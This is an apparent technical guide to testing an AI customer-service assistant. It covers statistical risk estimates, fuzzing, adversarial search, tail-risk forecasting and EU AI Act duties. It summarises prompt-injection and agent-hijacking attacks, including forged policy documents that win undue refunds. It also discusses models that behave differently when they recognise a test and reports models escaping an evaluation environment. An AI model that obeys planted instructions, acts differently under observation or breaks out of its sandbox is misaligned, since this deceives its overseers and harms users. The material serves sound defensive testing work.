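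The estimate works because an input's behaviour is absent from the other $n-1$ inputs only if it occurred once in the record. The fraction $f_1/n$ is therefore the share of inputs that would have revealed a new behaviour if they had come last.

Suppose the shop generates 10,000 dialogues and sorts them into behaviour classes by the sequence of tools the assistant called. If 30 classes contain only one dialogue, the estimated discovery probability, which is the chance that the next dialogue from the same generator shows a new sequence, is 30/10,000, or 0.3 percent. The estimated risk that the next dialogue reveals a failure is no higher than that.

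If a reliable oracle had checked all 10,000 dialogues, the $3/n$ rule would give a limit of 0.03 percent, ten times lower. Good–Turing helps more when checking is slow. Suppose the dialogues fall into 200 classes, and all the dialogues in a class pass or fail together. Someone can then read just 200 dialogues, one from each class. If all of them are acceptable, any failure must come from a class that hasn't appeared yet. The tester can also use the estimate to judge whether more testing is likely to show anything new. Unlike the $3/n$ limit, the estimate is not a 95 percent confidence bound.

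If the generator writes only English dialogues, a fault that affects only Turkish speakers has no effect on either figure.

### Several new behaviours in one run

In ordinary programs, one input usually runs through many blocks of code. Good–Turing then estimates the expected number of new blocks per input, called the coverage rate, which can be much higher than the probability of finding any new block. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program. After 99 runs, four blocks have been reached exactly once. The 100th run enters a long, unexplored part of the program, and the number of blocks reached exactly once rises to 1,021. Good–Turing now gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

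Their estimator counts runs instead of blocks:

$$\hat m = \frac{\text{runs containing at least one block that no other run reached}}{n}.$$

Only three of the 100 runs qualify, so the estimate is 3 percent. Lee and Böhme call the method dependency-aware because it counts blocks that always appear together in a run as one.

They tested it on eight ordinary programs, including a database and several image libraries, using a fuzzer without feedback. They repeated each 24-hour campaign 20 times per program. To measure the true discovery probability at any point, they ran as many new inputs as they had run so far and counted how many reached new code. The new estimator had a smaller average error than Good–Turing on all eight programs. Its error ranged from 2 percent of Good–Turing's on Sqlite3 to 95 percent on Libpng, with a median of about 20 percent.

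The difference matters to a tester who wants to stop once discoveries become rare enough. The next table gives the average number of minutes until the discovery probability fell to a target, and until each estimator's estimate did.

| Program | Target | Measured | New estimator | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 356 |
| Freetype2 | 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 92 | 355 |
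| Libpng | 1 in 10 million | 292 | 539 | 565 |
| Libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 2 | 567 | 781 |

Both estimators did badly on Libpcap, which reads captured network traffic, because the fuzzer found little new code. This is also a reason to distrust a low discovery probability. A fuzzer that never gets past the four-character header of the shop's order files will soon stop finding anything new, although it has tested almost nothing.

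Lee and Böhme also compared the estimates with the actual chance of finding a bug, using four programs in which the fuzzer could find crashes within a day. Good–Turing's average error was between 124 and 3,557 times the true residual risk, and the new estimator's was between 39 and 348 times. These averages imply a three- to 20-fold improvement, whereas the abstract reports one to two orders of magnitude. The estimates are too high, which is the safer error, but a tester who waits for a low one may keep testing long after the real risk is small.

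Feedback makes estimation harder. When AFL begins to mutate a newly saved input, the next inputs come from a different distribution, so the earlier record no longer describes them. The Good–Turing estimate then tends to be too low. In Böhme's preliminary study in 2018, the estimates worked reasonably well for AFL on six programs, but Lee and Böhme found much larger errors. One existing correction, which counts only the inputs since the fuzzer last saved a seed, gave estimates that were too low by a factor of more than 100 on every program. Their own version for feedback-guided fuzzing gave estimates that were too high by a factor of about 33 on average, though overestimating is the safer error.

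### Behaviour classes for a language model

To use these estimates on the assistant, the shop needs a fixed generator. A language model can serve as one if it writes every dialogue independently from the same prompt and settings. The generator is no longer fixed if the tester shows the model earlier dialogues and asks for something different, or if the search keeps successful prompts and mutates them, as LLM-Fuzzer does. The assistant's replies can vary randomly, because the tester can treat the whole dialogue, including the replies, as the item sampled.

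The shop also needs an agreed list of behaviour classes, and this is harder to get, because someone has to decide when two conversations count as the same behaviour. The same 10,000 dialogues could give any of these invented results:

| Dialogues count as the same if they have | Classes that occur once | Estimated discovery probability |
|---|---|---|
| the same set of tools | 2 | 0.02% |
| the same sequence of tool calls | 30 | 0.3% |
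| the same sequence and the same topic | 400 | 4% |
| identical wording | 10,000 | 100% |

Dividing the classes more finely can never reduce the number that occur once, so a tester who wants a low figure can always get one by using broad classes. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show a similar effect on real data. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all the states that appear fewer than $\tau$ times in a sample:

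$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\},$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of state $x$, and $N_n(x)$ is how often it appears among $n$ observations. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 1$, this is the probability of meeting a state that isn't in the sample at all.

One of the datasets contains 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity, such as walking, gives 14 states. Adding sensor tilt gives 44, and adding movement intensity gives 78. The blind-spot mass rose as the number of states grew, although the recordings stayed the same.

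When a second set of recordings was divided into still finer states, about 95 percent of the probability fell in states with fewer than five observations. The figure was also about 95 percent for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Pal and colleagues take the match as evidence that the problem is general, but it is weak evidence because they chose how finely to divide the states in both cases. Their abstract describes the method as Good–Turing estimation, but the results use each state's observed frequency as its probability. This gives every unseen state a probability of zero, so it can't estimate the chance of meeting one. The study supports the narrower point that the share of probability in rarely observed states depends on how finely the states are divided.

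For the shop, the classes need to be fine enough that all the dialogues in a class pass or fail together. Classes based on the sequence of tool calls are too coarse. A dialogue in which the assistant quotes a 60-day return period may contain the same calls as thousands in which it correctly says 30. The failure then belongs to a class already seen in testing, so the discovery probability is no longer an upper bound on the residual risk.

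### When an attack finds nothing

An adversarial tester tries only some of the inputs that an attacker could send, so the success rate of the best attack found is only a lower bound on that of the best possible attack. If every attack fails, the lower bound is close to zero, which tells the tester almost nothing new because a success rate cannot be negative. The test provides no upper bound, because an untried input may still work every time.

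If 3,000 independent attacks from a fixed generator all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of further attacks from that generator would succeed. But an opponent doesn't have to choose attacks at random, and that fraction may include a sentence that always works.

A directed search doesn't support even the 0.1 percent figure. Each attempt depends on the ones before it, so the shop may learn little more from 1,000 rewritings of one forged policy document than from the first ten. The search also deliberately shifts its distribution towards inputs that look promising. This makes it better at finding failures, but it means the attempts can't be counted as independent draws from a fixed distribution.

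The tester can still limit the estimated chance of a failure being found by treating each whole search as one trial. If ten independent searches by the same automated attacker find no failure, the chance that another search would find one is below 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Lowering this limit to 1 percent would take about 300 such searches, or 240,000 queries at 800 per search. The tester can also check the search on copies of the assistant with planted weaknesses. If it finds all 20 of them, it probably misses fewer than 14 percent of weaknesses of that kind, though real ones may be harder to find.

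Jones and colleagues point out that optimised searches can err by finding inputs so unusual that no user would ever send them. They can also miss common failures by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck before they reach the worst one.

### Forecasting from near misses

All the limits so far treat each output as a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close each query came to failing. They start with each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a failure. This probability can vary greatly between queries even when it is far too small to produce a failure in testing. The riskiest queries in a small test help predict the riskiest in a much larger deployment.

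The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. For many distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) predicts that at the high end

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries. The line implies that $-\log p$ for the riskiest of $n$ queries shrinks as a power of $n$. The next table shows an invented case in which $-\log p$ halves each time $n$ grows tenfold.

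| Number of queries | $-\ln p$ of the riskiest | Probability of a failure on that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A developer who sent each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would fail 8 percent of the time.

In the main experiment, one model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They measured risk as the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes a single calculation per query. The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell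 curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. The share within a factor of ten was 86 percent when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

These errors are large, but many of the probabilities were so small that a factor of 50 made no practical difference. A harder test counted harmful answers in any wording. The researchers detected these by sampling 100 or 500 replies per query and looking for a keyword. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecast of the highest risk was off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75 percent of cases, it correctly predicted whether any query would fail more than half the time.

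The largest deployments in these tests were about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, which is still small enough to check directly. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they haven't tested it at that scale. They also assumed that evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution and that attackers didn't adapt to the model.

### When the forecast is too low

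Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for some distributions, the forecast minus the true highest score is

$$T + C - G.$$

$T$ is noise from a small sample. With ten scores, it tends to make the forecast too high, because the riskiest query in a test is on average more extreme than its rank suggests. $C$ comes from any curve in what should be a straight line, and can make the forecast too high or too low. $G$ is the error from a rare, risky kind of query that occurs in deployment but not in the evaluation, and it always lowers the forecast.

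An evaluation can miss a rare type of prompt that later appears in deployment. One experiment deliberately created this problem in a game where a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so an evaluation of 44 prompts has about an 87 percent chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94 percent chance of including at least one. A method that uses only the ordinary prompts cannot predict how the model will respond to the optimised ones.

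The forecast also failed on real messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

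Jones and colleagues found underestimates in only a third of cases. The difference may be partly due to the kind of query. Their queries for each substance came from one generator with one prompt. Real users write in many more ways, so a small sample of their queries is more likely to miss a risky kind. The shop's customers write more like these users.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it until its riskiest responses follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. A gentler version for the toxic prompts reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. But training against a risk score can make the score unreliable. Their score was based only on the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. They checked for this in a separate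 experiment with 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained model in none.

### The rare reply to a single prompt

A forecast of this kind needs each query's failure probability, which takes many samples to measure if failures are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single reply can miss. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 random replies per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

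Some of these successes may be false alarms by the judge, a version of StrongREJECT, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of attempts. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, and its errors were independent, then with 10,000 attempts per request it would flag at least one reply to about 63 percent of requests, even if the model never failed.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal values to make a less safe copy, sampled replies from the copy, and gave each reply a weight according to how likely the original model was to write it. If $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy write reply $y$, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ replies is

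$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, h(y_i).$$

Suppose the copy gives a harmful reply 30 percent of the time, and the original is 3,000 times less likely to write each of those replies. The original then gives one of them with probability 0.3/3,000, or one in 10,000. A tester who takes 500 samples from each would see about 150 harmful replies from the copy and probably none from the original.

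The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the copy rarely writes the kind of harmful reply that the original gives, a small sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, so the shop couldn't use it on a model it rents from a supplier.

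Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at drawing harmful replies. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but an estimated 19 percent chance of doing so for the riskiest rewording. A very low figure for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will reply safely when a customer asks for the same thing in other words.

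Measuring many prompts is more informative. The researchers used a random 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the chance of meeting a high-risk prompt among the rest. The predictions were close, but rewordings of almost every request would have appeared in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of known requests, which is easier than predicting it for requests on new subjects.

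In a forum post, Pernice and Aranguri describe a method that may need even fewer samples. They blend a model with a less safe version of it, measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to separate requests that the model sometimes obeyed from those it refused 100,000 times. That test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates each probability. The method also depends on the logarithm of the compliance rate following a straight line. They observed this on one small model and have no theory that guarantees it.

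### Does the assistant behave the same way in a test?

Every conclusion above, whether from sampled conversations, fuzzing or attacks, depends on the system behaving the same way in use as in testing. A different temperature setting or a supplier update can make it behave differently.

A language model may also pass a test because the conversation looks like a test. If the customer's name is "Test User", the order number is 12345678 and the refund tool always returns the same message, the model has enough clues to recognise that the conversation is artificial. This can affect the result even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, because training may have rewarded more careful replies in conversations that look like tests.

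Suppose the assistant recognises 90 percent of the shop's 3,000 test conversations as tests and never fails in those, but treats the other 10 percent as real. Only those 300 conversations then provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, or from 20 to 200 failures a day. If the assistant recognises all of them, the clean result provides no evidence about real use, and a larger test of the same kind doesn't help because the extra conversations contain the same clues.

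The shop can measure how well the model recognizes tests by mixing test conversations with real ones, after removing personal details, and asking the model which are which. With equal numbers of each, a model that is right half the time is doing no better than guessing. A higher score shows that the conversations contain clues the model can use to tell them apart, but doesn't show that it acts on those clues when nobody asks.

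A tester can check whether the assistant behaves differently in artificial conversations by replacing the obvious signs of a test with realistic names and order numbers, running both versions many times and comparing the results. Serious failures may be too rare to show a difference, so the comparison should include something common, such as how often the assistant passes a customer to a human. If it does so in 12 percent of the realistic conversations but only 3 percent of the artificial ones, the shop shouldn't apply the $3/n$ limit from the artificial ones to its customers. Equal rates would be reassuring about handoffs to humans, but the assistant could still handle refunds or privacy differently in the two versions.

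## Which test to use for which part of a generative system

A tester can choose methods for each part of a generative system by asking three questions:

1. Can someone write down what acceptable behaviour is? If so, write test cases from that description and run them after every change.
2. Can an opponent write text that reaches this part? If so, search for the worst input that the opponent could send.
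3. Can a program recognise a failure at little cost? If so, generate inputs in bulk. If not, test fewer inputs and have people check some of the results.

| Part | Can someone write down acceptable behaviour? | Is there an opponent? | Can a program recognise a failure cheaply? | Tests to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code around the model | Yes | Yes, through the website or the model | Yes | Ordinary tests and fuzzing, plus security tests of who can see which data |
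| Ordinary answers | The facts, but not every wording | Rarely | Seldom | Test cases run repeatedly, and a sample of real conversations |
| Refusals and filters | Only for clear cases | Yes | Sometimes | Adversarial search, plus test cases with harmless requests |
| Agents that use tools | Forbidden actions, but not every good plan | Yes, if they read outsiders' text | Yes, for actions | Adversarial search scored by actions, plus fuzzing of the tools |

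Many parts need more than one method. If all three answers are mostly no, as with the shop's nightly stock summaries, people have to read a random sample of real outputs.

### The 50-euro limit belongs in code

Engineers can sometimes make a requirement easier to test by moving it. If the 50-euro limit is only a sentence in the prompt, it holds only as long as the model obeys, and any customer can try to talk the model out of it. The refund tool can enforce the same limit in every conversation:

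```
def pay_refund(order, amount):
    if not (amount > 0 and order.paid + amount <= 50):
        return "needs human approval"
    send_payment(order, amount)
    order.paid = order.paid + amount
```

This version assumes that the limit applies to the whole order, so a second payment of 40 euros needs approval. It also blocks −45 and NaN, which the simpler check `amount > 50` let through. Neither of the following tests requires a model call. With the payment step switched off, a program can try all 20,001 amounts from −100 to 100 euros in one-cent steps almost instantly. An ordinary test should also send two requests for 40 euros at the same moment, because both might read `order.paid` before either changes it, and the shop would then pay 80 euros.

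*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence for moving rules out of the model. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets across nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, prevented all leaks, in 15,000 attacks. A different attacker might still beat that filter, for example by getting the model to write a secret in a form it doesn't recognise. The refund limit is easier to enforce because the code only has to compare numbers.

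Code can also enforce the privacy requirement, if the order lookup returns an order only to the customer who placed it. But code can't stop a customer from getting 40 euros back instead of 32 by falsely saying that a box is unopened. Both amounts are under the limit, so the refund still depends on whether the assistant accepts the claim.

### Answers, filters and agents

Fuzzing techniques can also be used to test ordinary answers, even when there is no opponent. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) presents LEST, a method that mutates prompts to check whether a model's documented behaviour stays consistent. LEST generates prompts without using the model's replies, whereas LLM-Fuzzer builds on prompts that have succeeded. The shop could take "the return period is 30 days" as the documented behaviour and vary the product, tone and spelling of the question. If a tester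 draws these variations independently from a fixed generator, the $3/n$ rule applies to questions from that generator, but still not to questions from customers.

An attack search finds the attacks that get past a filter, but not the honest customers the filter blocks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. The models had learned to reject harmless text because it came late in the prompt or contained words common in attacks. They also did worse on harmless prompts about topics missing from their defence training.

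Each of these shortcuts suggests a test case for the shop. One could be "Please ignore my last message, I've found the receipt", since "ignore" is common in attacks. Another could put the same question at the start and end of a long message, and a third could ask about a product the shop has just started selling. In each case the expected result is an answer from the assistant, so these are conventional tests.

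For agents, testers can list the forbidden actions and have a program check for them. They should report the attack success rate for each action, because an average can hide the dangerous ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards institute, describes tests of five malicious tasks. These ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger to copying a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Planted instructions succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, and 80 percent when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. The average did not show that downloading and running a malicious script was both likely to succeed and very harmful.

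The shop can't rely on a more capable model to resist such attacks either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe and reports that the number of successful attacks did not consistently fall as models became more capable.

### A plan for 100,000 model calls

Suppose the shop's budget allows 100,000 model calls before its next release. An average test conversation uses five. The assistant makes four while it reads messages, uses its tools and replies, and a second model makes one to grade the reply or write the customer's message. The budget therefore covers 20,000 conversations.

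| Approach | Tests | Conversations | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 40 test cases, run 100 times each | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Quality assurance | a random sample of real customers' messages | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Fuzzing | odd or malformed messages and order records | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Adversarial testing | 20 searches of 500 attempts each | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Adversarial testing | reruns of successful attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |

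The 40 test cases are the 16 pairwise tests plus 24 for boundary values, privacy and past faults. Running each case 100 times lets the tester use the 90-pass requirement worked out earlier.

If the 3,000 sampled messages contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 percent, or 20 failures a day. A judge model with a 2 percent false-positive rate would flag about 60 acceptable replies, which a person could read in an hour.

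Fuzzing gets the fewest model calls because most of it runs without the model. The fuzzer can run the refund tool, the order lookup and the code that reads the model's requests tens of millions of times a day. It uses the 2,000 conversations to send odd inputs through the whole system, such as empty messages, twenty-page messages and product names cut in half. Coded rules then check every payment and lookup.

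The attack searches get half the budget because anyone can use the chat window, and a search may need hundreds of attempts to find one weakness. Ten searches imitate the dishonest customer and ten imitate the review writer. If all ten searches for one opponent fail, the chance that another search of the same kind would succeed could still be as high as 26 percent. If an early search succeeds, the shop should repair the fault before running the rest, because otherwise they would test a version that is about to change.

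Moving the 10,000 search conversations to the random sample would lower the limit on ordinary failures from 20 a day to about 5. If only the shop's staff could use the assistant, that would be a better use of the money. For a public chat window, it would leave the shop knowing almost nothing about deliberate attacks.

The next table shows which methods would probably catch five invented faults.

| Fault | Test cases | Sampled messages | Fuzzing | Attack searches |
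|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells everyone that the return period is 14 days | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| It misstates the policy to one customer in 5,000, who writes in Turkish about an opened item on day 31 | missed | 45% chance | missed | missed |
| A stray space in an order number brings up another customer's order | missed | caught only if a customer typed one | caught | caught only by luck |
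| A forged policy document gets a refund that isn't due | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| The assistant forgets the 30-day rule after 20 messages | missed | missed | missed | missed |

Fuzzing misses the wrong return period because its coded rules check payments and lookups but not the meaning of a reply. No method finds the last fault because the planned conversations are too short. Testing conversations of 25 messages would reveal it, but each would use at least 25 model calls instead of five. The plan already uses the whole budget, so adding 200 such conversations would require cutting at least 5,000 calls elsewhere.

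### Testing agents in isolation

An adversarial test tries to make an agent do harm, so a successful test on a live system causes real damage. The shop's 20 searches, for example, could trigger real refunds. In one of CAISI's tests, the planted text contained instructions to download and run a program from an untrusted web address. CAISI gave the agent simulated tools and a command line inside a container, an isolated environment that stood in for the user's computer.

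Agents can also reach real systems outside the test environment, and developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had done so during evaluations. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The environment therefore has to block access to everything outside it, because telling an agent to stay inside is not enough.

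The shop's test environment needs a copy of the order database with invented customers, a payment tool that records requests without paying them, and passwords that don't work on any live system. If the shop rents its model, it can block every network connection except the one to the supplier. Before the first search, an ordinary test should try to reach an outside website from inside the environment and pass only if the connection fails. Someone should also watch the logs and be able to stop the run.

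Isolation can make a test easier for the model to recognise, so the simulated tools should return varied and plausible results. According to PYMNTS, the Hugging Face incident strengthened calls for more realistic test environments that also give models fewer opportunities to manipulate the evaluation.

### From a successful attack to a regression test

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends adversarial testing in two stages. During exploration, people or automated attackers look for prompts that make the system break its safety, privacy or scope rules. During consolidation, the team sorts the successful attacks and turns some into repeatable test cases, which it adds to its policy, privacy or factual test suites.

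Suppose one of the shop's searches finds a forged policy document that gets an undue refund in 30 percent of attempts. The tester should first rerun it in fresh conversations to check that rate, and can then cut the document down to the shortest text that still works. The stored test case contains this text, the order record, the assistant's settings and the rule that the test fails if the assistant requests a refund for an item the warehouse hasn't received. This rule is based on the assistant's action, so it will still work if an update changes how the assistant words its replies.

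The number of runs needed after a repair depends on the attack's old success rate $p$. If the repair changed nothing, $r$ independent runs would all pass with probability

$$(1-p)^r.$$

If a repair had no effect, an attack that worked 30 percent of the time would have less than a 5 percent chance of failing nine times in a row. For an attack that worked 2 percent of the time, it takes 149 runs to get below 5 percent. Passing this test suggests that the repair had some effect, but the attack may still work occasionally. If the repair only reduced the success rate from 30 to 5 percent, the attack would still have a 63 percent chance of failing all nine times. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the new rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs in which the attack never succeeds.

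Results also pass between the other methods. Test cases written from the policy can serve as seeds for the fuzzer and as natural openings for an attack. If the fuzzer finds that an older refund tool accepts NaN, an adversarial tester can try to make the model write NaN in a call to that tool. An attack can also expose a missing requirement. If a customer gets a full refund by calling a kettle faulty, the shop has to write a rule for faulty items before anyone can judge whether the assistant was wrong.

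According to NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, when testers find an attack that works on one model, the company can store it in garak, an open-source tool that tries known attacks on other models. NVIDIA warns that a perfect score on such a test can't show that a model is secure, although a low score does show that it has weaknesses.

### Fixes that fit only the known attacks

In *MetaDefense* (2025), researchers knew exactly which attacks a defence had seen. They trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful questions asked directly, then tested it on questions put into three unfamiliar templates. The threat model also let the attacker fine-tune the model, which the shop's customers can't do. All the existing defences greatly reduced the success rate of direct questions, so a regression suite of such questions would have shown a successful repair. But the success rates for the three new templates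 stayed very high. With a template that dictates how the reply should begin, the defended models did little better than a model with no safety training.

CAISI found a similar gap in a commercial model. It tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted earlier attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest existing attack succeeded against it 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace and tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so they did not depend on details of the workplace tasks. The model is now old, and its resistance to the earlier attacks may not have come from training on them. Even so, a team that tested only the stored attacks would have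 badly underestimated the risk.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average, while the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. The gap on Llama 3.1 8B was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. The text of the adaptive attacks could be revised after each result, so some of the gap may come from more attempts rather than new ideas.

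Filters have the same weakness, and the usual way of testing them can hide it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used the internal values of four language models and 18 datasets to train classifiers that separate attacks from harmless prompts. In a standard test, the classifier trains on some prompts from each dataset and is tested on others. The study also tried leaving one whole dataset out of training at a time.

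AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. The standard test gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than the test on unseen datasets. Another classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6 percent of the time, so a filter can score well by recognising a dataset's style instead of attacks.

The shop can apply the same idea to its own repairs. If it has attacks from three sources, such as its own searches, a public collection and an outside tester, it can give the engineers two of the sets and keep the third for the test. Once the engineers have changed the assistant in response to the third set, that set becomes a regression suite, and the shop needs another unseen one. A new adaptive search is an even better test, because an opponent won't be limited to the three sources.

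### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to test. One, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page (consolidated text of July 27, 2026), requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before putting them on the market or into service. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

This resembles conventional quality assurance with a required pass rate. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants might decide in advance that no more than one application in 1,000 may be misread. By the $3/n$ rule, it would need to test about 3,000 randomly sampled applications and find none misread. Article 9 doesn't set the numbers, but setting them beforehand prevents a provider from choosing a threshold that its results already meet.

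Article 9 also requires providers to estimate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which may call for adversarial tests, although it doesn't name that method. It uses "residual risk" to mean whatever risk remains after the provider's safety measures, a broader meaning than fuzzing researchers give the term. Someone has to judge that risk acceptable, and a failure rate alone is not enough to make that judgment.

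*Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing. It sets no threshold and no minimum number of attempts. Attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, so the documentation is much more useful if it states that number. Neither article mentions fuzzing.

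An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to the press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* states that most high-risk systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

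Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The shop's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, because answering questions about kettles is not one of the listed uses. Article 55 may apply to the supplier of its model, but the supplier tests for large-scale dangers such as help with chemical weapons and has no reason to check the shop's order lookup. The shop must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, under a rule that has applied since August 2, 2026. It can put a fixed notice in the chat window and check it with an ordinary test. It should also repeatedly ask the assistant whether it is human, because the assistant's answers can contradict the notice.

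### Standards and guidance

International standards give more advice on choosing tests, but following them is generally voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series in November 2025. Part 2 applies existing software testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on a system's risks. Its final draft includes tests of data and models, ways to design test cases, and coverage measures.

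Other parts of the series are unfinished. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation, and ISO (2026) lists it as a draft. Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming, but DIN, the German standards body, still lists it as an approved work item on its project page, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. Part 8 will cover systems that turn prompts into text. According to its ISO page, a working group has prepared a draft that combines quality assessment with red teaming.

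NIST's recent guidance also consists largely of drafts. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026, which gives voluntary advice on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Public comment on that draft closed on October 6, 2026. NIST also plans to propose a more general testing standard, which is still an outline.

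The best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover red teaming or evaluations of agents. It says that agents raise additional questions, including how to configure the isolated test environment, and refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.
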